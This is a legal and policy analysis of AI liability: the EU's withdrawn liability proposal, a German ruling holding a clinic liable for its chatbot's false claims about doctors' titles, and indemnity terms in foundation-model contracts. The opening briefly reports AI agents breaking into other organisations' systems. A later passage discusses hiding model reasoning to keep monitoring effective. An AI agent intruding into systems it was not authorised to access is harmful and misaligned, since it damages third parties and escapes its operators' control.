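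The dispute returned after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal in a Strasbourg debate on 22 October, according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. He said that national governments had been very reluctant to proceed, and that the AI Act and the new product rules already covered some aspects of liability. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that those demanding more regulation were living on a different planet.

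Síkela was right that existing laws cover part of the problem, but they miss most of the hacking cases. The product rules protect only individuals, so a company can't claim under them when an agent damages its servers. The rules also apply only to products that have been placed on the market or put into service, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that the debate includes harm from systems still in testing. A company whose servers are damaged can still sue under national negligence law, but it has to prove fault and causation without the help that the withdrawn proposal would have offered.

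When the Commission withdrew the proposal, it said it would assess whether a new one was warranted. Renew Europe, a liberal group in the Parliament, raised that promise again on 10 November in *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) and asked how easily families could get redress when a chatbot harms a child. The new product rules cover medically recognised psychological harm, but a family would still have to persuade a court that the chatbot's words were part of a defective product and not merely information.

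## Indemnity clauses in foundation model contracts

A company can be liable for its chatbot's words whether or not those words count as a product. On 12 May 2026, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a cosmetic clinic responsible under unfair competition law for false claims its chatbot had made to a website visitor. The court did not decide what the clinic could recover from the firms that supplied the chatbot. Such recovery depends mostly on contracts, and the standard contracts for general-purpose models offer customers little protection unless the claim concerns intellectual property.

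### The clinic that had to answer for its chatbot

Two doctors known in the German media as Dr Rick and Dr Nick run the clinic, Aesthetify. Neither is a qualified specialist. In April 2025, somebody asked the chatbot whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes and offered an appointment. When asked again, it gave the doctors two other specialist titles that don't exist in Germany.

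Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published the judgment. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the false answers. It said an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's web pages and FAQs, which never called the two men specialists. It also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes.

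The court rejected every argument. It treated the chatbot as a tool that the clinic used to talk to customers and could adequately control. The best evidence of control was that, after the association complained, the clinic had the chatbot changed to answer neutrally when asked about specialist titles and added a filter for the German word for "specialist". The court accepted that outsiders could not trace how the chatbot reached an answer, but held that this made no legal difference. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm article, concludes that the output counts as the company's own conduct as long as the company can sufficiently influence the system.

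The court added that the clinic would have lost even under a test based on care. Customers were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and the clinic or its contractor should have foreseen that the chatbot might invent an answer. The clinic was also responsible for the contractor's failure.

Liability in Hamm therefore depended on control rather than understanding. That is reasonable when a company can fix the fault with a word filter. It would be harsher on the hospital, which can switch off the pneumonia system but can't correct it.

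The case was a small one about advertising rather than a diagnosis. The clinic must stop making the claims and pay 260 euros plus interest towards the cost of the association's warning letter, and could be fined up to 250,000 euros for each future breach. The court gave permission to appeal, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final as of June. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares it to a 2024 Canadian decision that also refused to treat a company's chatbot as a third party. DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability for chatbot statements on companies' own websites, though two minor cases are weak evidence of a trend.

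If the outside firm had promised that the chatbot would describe the doctors correctly, the clinic might recover the 260 euros and its legal costs for breach of contract. The firm could then try to recover that money from the language model's supplier. Suppose the supplier was OpenAI.

### What OpenAI covers and what its customers cover

OpenAI's business customers agree to a general contract, the Services Agreement, and to separate terms for particular products. The May 2025 version of the Services Agreement makes the customer solely responsible for using outputs and for judging whether they are accurate enough for its purpose. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of company terms. The older version can still govern earlier disputes and order forms both sides had already signed.

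Both sides give indemnities. OpenAI's promise about outputs is in its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, and the other promises in the table come from the 2025 agreement.

| What the outsider's claim is about | Who covers it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's service infringes intellectual property | OpenAI |
| An output infringes intellectual property | OpenAI, with six exclusions |
| An output causes another kind of harm, such as a wrong diagnosis | Customer |
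| The customer's own application, built on OpenAI's model | Customer |
| The customer used the service in breach of the agreement | Customer |

The third row follows from the definition of "Customer Content", which includes the model's outputs as well as the customer's inputs. The customer indemnifies OpenAI against claims related to this content, so if the consumer association had sued OpenAI over the false titles and won, OpenAI could have asked its customer to pay. The customer could not have asked OpenAI to cover the claim against the clinic, because that claim did not involve intellectual property.

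Without an indemnity, a customer can still sue OpenAI for breach of contract. But the 2025 agreement generally caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and excludes liability for indirect losses such as lost profits. Neither restriction applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The cap also does not apply to indemnities, so the customer's promise to cover claims about outputs has no upper limit.

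OpenAI's own promise about outputs does not apply if:

- the customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe;
- they "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features";
- somebody modified the output or combined it with products from outside OpenAI;
- they had no right to use the input or the fine-tuning files that produced the output;
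- the claim is about trademarks and the customer used the output in trade;
- the infringing content came from a third party's offering.

The second exclusion resembles the blame form of the proposal. Suppose a marketing agency generates an article, OpenAI's tool links one paragraph to a newspaper story, and the agency publishes the paragraph without looking at the link. If the newspaper sues for $500,000, the agency may have to pay all of it. The risk moves back to the agency because it ignored information OpenAI gave it about that particular output.

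But the exclusion is cruder than a division of fault, because it removes all of the protection rather than a share of it. Nor does it clearly require OpenAI to show that the ignored feature would have revealed the problem. It also applies only to the protection OpenAI chose to offer, which does not cover injuries to patients, so it would not affect a hospital whose doctor ignored a warning about asthma.

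OpenAI also excludes test versions of its products from any indemnity. Customers who use its agent features are responsible for what the agents do and for overseeing them. Users of ChatGPT for Healthcare must verify its information and exercise independent judgment "without relying primarily or solely on the output", and may not use it to analyse medical images. These conditions closely follow the FDA's criteria for exempt software, and OpenAI could cite them against a hospital that relied on the product too heavily.

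### Other providers and open-weight models

OpenAI's competitors also began by promising to cover intellectual property claims. In September 2023, Microsoft announced that it would defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims over outputs if they had used the built-in guardrails and content filters. In October, Google made separate promises about its training data and its models' outputs, but the promise about outputs excluded customers who set out to infringe. Anthropic's commercial terms have covered copyright claims over authorised use since January 2024.

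None of the indemnities in these announcements covered losses from a wrong diagnosis or a biased hiring decision. Copyright claims are easier for a provider to insure, because the provider chose the training data and can filter outputs that copy it. A medical claim depends on a patient the provider knows nothing about. This is a fair reason to charge more for covering medical uses, but a weaker reason to refuse any coverage when the fault was in the model.

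Customers usually get no indemnity for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The licence provides the software "as is", makes users solely responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose, and excludes the developer's liability for damages unless the law or a written agreement requires otherwise. Ordinary users don't have to indemnify the developer, but a company that resells the model with its own warranty must do so for claims that result from that warranty.

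A medical software vendor that chooses an open model gives up indemnity against copyright claims, but it loses no cover for injuries, because a closed provider would not have offered any. In return, it can keep the exact version it used on patients for as long as it likes and read all of the reasoning text the model generates.

### Two studies of standard terms

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two annotators read each service's terms, 21 documents in total, and answered 59 questions about them. All six services made users liable for outputs and accepted no liability themselves. None gave any assurance of accuracy or explained how users could control the outputs they were liable for. Every provider except Google explicitly prohibited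 reverse engineering.

Mistral's terms barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI laws required it. If a clinic noticed a dangerous pattern before it had a legal duty to report it, the clause could delay the clinic's warning to a regulator.

The study excluded business terms, so it doesn't show what a hospital would sign. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) comes closer to professional use. Two researchers compared 14 documents covering nine AI coding tools, last accessed on 12 February 2026. The providers generally gave users rights in the code but left them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. The providers differed more on indemnities. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains required users to cover certain claims against the provider, whereas OpenAI covered some claims over outputs for its business customers.

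Treude argues that these terms treat everything an agent does as the user's own action, no matter how autonomously the agent acted. This works when a programmer accepts or rejects one line of code at a time, but less well when an agent rewrites forty files overnight, because the programmer may be responsible for changes that no one could realistically have reviewed.

Both studies cover published terms, which large customers can often renegotiate. In OpenAI's 2025 agreement, for example, a signed order form takes priority over the standard terms. A hospital chain might have better protection than either study suggests, but a small clinic that accepts the standard terms probably doesn't.

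### A million-dollar loss and a hundred-thousand-dollar cap

Suppose the vendor of the pneumonia system built it on another company's model and paid that company $100,000 over the past year. A patient suffers permanent injury, her losses come to $1 million, and the hospital was not careless. A court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the vendor and 40 per cent to the model company, and the patient can collect the full amount from either. The contract between the two companies caps most claims at twelve months' fees and does not require the model company to indemnify the vendor for injuries.

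| Situation | Vendor bears | Model company bears |
|---|---|---|
| The contract has no terms on liability | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| The cap applies to the vendor's claim against the model company | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| The contract also excludes this loss as indirect | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The patient collects from the model company, which the vendor has promised to indemnify | $1,000,000 | $0 |
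| The claim was for copyright infringement, and the model company's indemnity covers it | $0 | $1,000,000 |

A vendor could dispute the second row. OpenAI's 2025 cap covers liability "under the Agreement", and the vendor could argue that its right to recover the model company's share comes from state law instead. If it won that argument, the vendor would bear $600,000.

The fourth row depends on the vendor's finances. If the vendor has only $300,000, the model company bears the other $700,000 despite the vendor's unlimited promise. A model company that relies on such promises has a reason to check whether its customers carry insurance, which would also help patients.

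The quality of the explanation does not directly affect these figures. The vendor in the second row bears $900,000 whether the model's account of its score was faithful or invented, unless supplying a false account amounted to gross negligence. A good explanation might change the court's original 60–40 split, but even if it cut the model company's share from 40 to 20 per cent, the company would still pay $100,000, because either share of the damages would exceed the cap. Once its share is well above the cap, the model company has little financial reason to improve its explanations.

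Without a liability cap, a model company that earns $100,000 a year from a medical vendor would face unlimited liability for uses it doesn't control. It can't sensibly accept that, and the vendor knows far more about the patients. If the model company had to price in a million-dollar claim from every medical customer, it might stop serving them. But a cap based on fees reflects neither the risk to patients nor the model company's ability to fix the fault. A higher cap for injuries, backed by insurance and a higher price, would address both concerns better.

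### Judging outputs without seeing how the model works

OpenAI's customers must evaluate its outputs but may not reverse-engineer the service. Pandit and colleagues conclude that consumers have responsibilities they can't fulfil without breaking the terms. This conclusion goes too far when a professional can check an output against an outside source, such as by looking up a cited case, but it is much stronger for a risk score.

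Even then, a vendor is probably free to rerun patients' records with asthma removed and compare the scores. This doesn't look like reverse engineering as OpenAI defined it in 2025, which covers stealing a model, extracting a copy of it, or trying to discover its underlying components. LIME is a harder case because it imitates part of the model. Nobody could sell that imitation as a rival to OpenAI's product, but a cautious lawyer might still want written permission. A customer that broke the ban could lose its protection against claims for indirect losses, and would have to cover outsiders' claims related to the breach.

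The vendor may also be unable to read what the model wrote while working out its answer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full chain of thought. It cited user experience and competitive advantage, since rivals could train their own models on the full text. It also wanted to monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI argued that this works only if the model can write freely, so it did not want to train the text to follow its policies or show users the untrained text. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but began summarising long passages with Claude 4 that May. It offered the full text to customers who arranged access through its sales team.

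The monitoring argument is a good reason to hide a model's reasoning from the public, because a court would learn less from reasoning that a company had trained to look respectable. But after a patient has been hurt, it doesn't justify hiding the reasoning from an expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The competitive argument is also weak in that case, because a few pages about one patient would hardly help a rival train a model.

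A summary creates a further problem for the doctor because it may misdescribe the full text, which may itself misdescribe how the model reached its answer. If the summary left out a colleague's guess that the full text had mentioned, the doctor could not be blamed for missing it. Only a comparison of the two would show the omission, so the model company has to keep both.

### A clause tied to the quality of explanations

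A hospital and a vendor could agree to make part of their liability depend on whether the explanations were faithful. The figures in this draft are illustrative, and the parties would negotiate their own.

1. Before delivery, a neutral assessor takes 1,000 pairs of real patient records that differ in no more than two respects. It uses the explanation of one patient's score to predict whether the other patient's score will be higher or lower. The system passes if at least 90 per cent of the predictions are right, both overall and for each listed group, including people with asthma.
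2. The result applies only to the version of the model, explanation method and baseline that the assessor tested. The vendor gives 60 days' notice of any change and pays for a new test. It keeps every version used on patients for as long as a patient could sue.
3. The vendor records each input, score, explanation and version number, along with any reasoning text, including text the doctor never sees. The hospital records what was on the screen, when the doctor opened it and what she decided.
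4. Within 14 days of a serious injury, the vendor gives the assessor access to the preserved version and the records, and lets it run altered inputs. No ban on reverse engineering applies to this work. The assessor protects trade secrets but gives its findings to both companies, and either may pass them to a court or regulator.
5. If the explanation was false and the doctor could not reasonably have known, the vendor reimburses whatever the hospital has to pay because she relied on it. The contract's ordinary cap does not apply. The vendor's limit is $5 million, and it carries insurance for that amount. If the explanation was faithful, the companies share the loss according to fault, and a warning counts against the hospital only if the doctor had the time and the power to act on it. If either company has lost its records, the assessor presumes that they would have supported the other.
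6. The two companies choose the assessor together and share its fee. It has worked for neither of them in the past three years, and either can challenge its findings in court.

Like researchers' faithfulness tests, the first test measures only average quality, so the clause needs a second test after the injury. The first test also doesn't measure whether doctors catch errors. The companies could add a trial that does, like the one suggested for exempt medical software, and agree to give warnings little weight if doctors in the trial mostly missed them.

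Suppose the screen attributes a patient's low score to her age, when asthma lowered it. The doctor sends her home, and a jury assigns the hospital 60 per cent of a $1 million loss. The assessor then finds that the explanation was false and that the doctor could not have known this. With an ordinary indemnity cap of $100,000, the hospital would bear at least $500,000 of its $600,000 share. Under the clause, it would recover the full $600,000 if its whole share resulted from relying on the explanation.

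A promise to preserve the model version would be the hardest to keep, because a vendor that uses another company's model online can't preserve it without that company's help. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets OpenAI update its services and requires it to notify customers only if an update materially reduces what the service can do. OpenAI also generally has to delete a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends. The vendor would therefore need either matching promises from the model company or an open-weight model it could store itself.

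Some parts of the clause are already familiar to these companies. In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, so a measured standard of explanation could become binding if OpenAI put it in the documentation. An outside test of explanations would be new, but OpenAI already gives customers, on request, an independent auditor's report on its security, which they also can't check for themselves.

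Small vendors might not be able to afford the assessor or the insurance, and hospitals would pay for both through higher prices. The clause makes most sense for systems that can cause serious injuries and whose outputs a professional can't check in any other way. The clause would cost more than it is worth for a tool that drafts letters.

Neither OpenAI's terms nor the Apache licence contains a clause like this, and no published contract seems to, although large customers may have negotiated something similar privately. The European Commission's draft clauses for public bodies that buy high-risk AI come closest. The 2023 version required the supplier to help explain individual decisions by naming the main factors and the changes that would have produced a different result. But it left liability to the rest of the contract, so the supplier's explanations had no effect on what the supplier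 would pay for an injury.

### Where the law overrides the contract

The clause would not stop an injured patient from suing either company, and under the EU's new product liability rules it could not limit a manufacturer's liability to her. In a hiring case, Colorado's ban on some indemnities could void the vendor's promise to reimburse the deployer.

California law, which governed OpenAI's 2025 agreement for most customers outside Europe, doesn't let a company contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury to others. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this rule also invalidates caps on damages for wilful injury, though companies can still cap damages for an ordinary breach of contract. A vendor that knowingly supplied false explanations to keep a customer might therefore be unable to rely on its cap, but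 a vendor that had only failed to test its explanations could probably still rely on it.

German law restricts standard terms more tightly. A company can't use them to exclude liability for gross negligence or for negligent injury to life, body or health, and the courts generally apply this rule to contracts between businesses too. Aesthetify could invoke these rules against a German contractor that had used such terms, but the contractor might not be able to rely on them against OpenAI, because OpenAI's 2025 agreement was governed by Irish law for customers in the European Economic Area.
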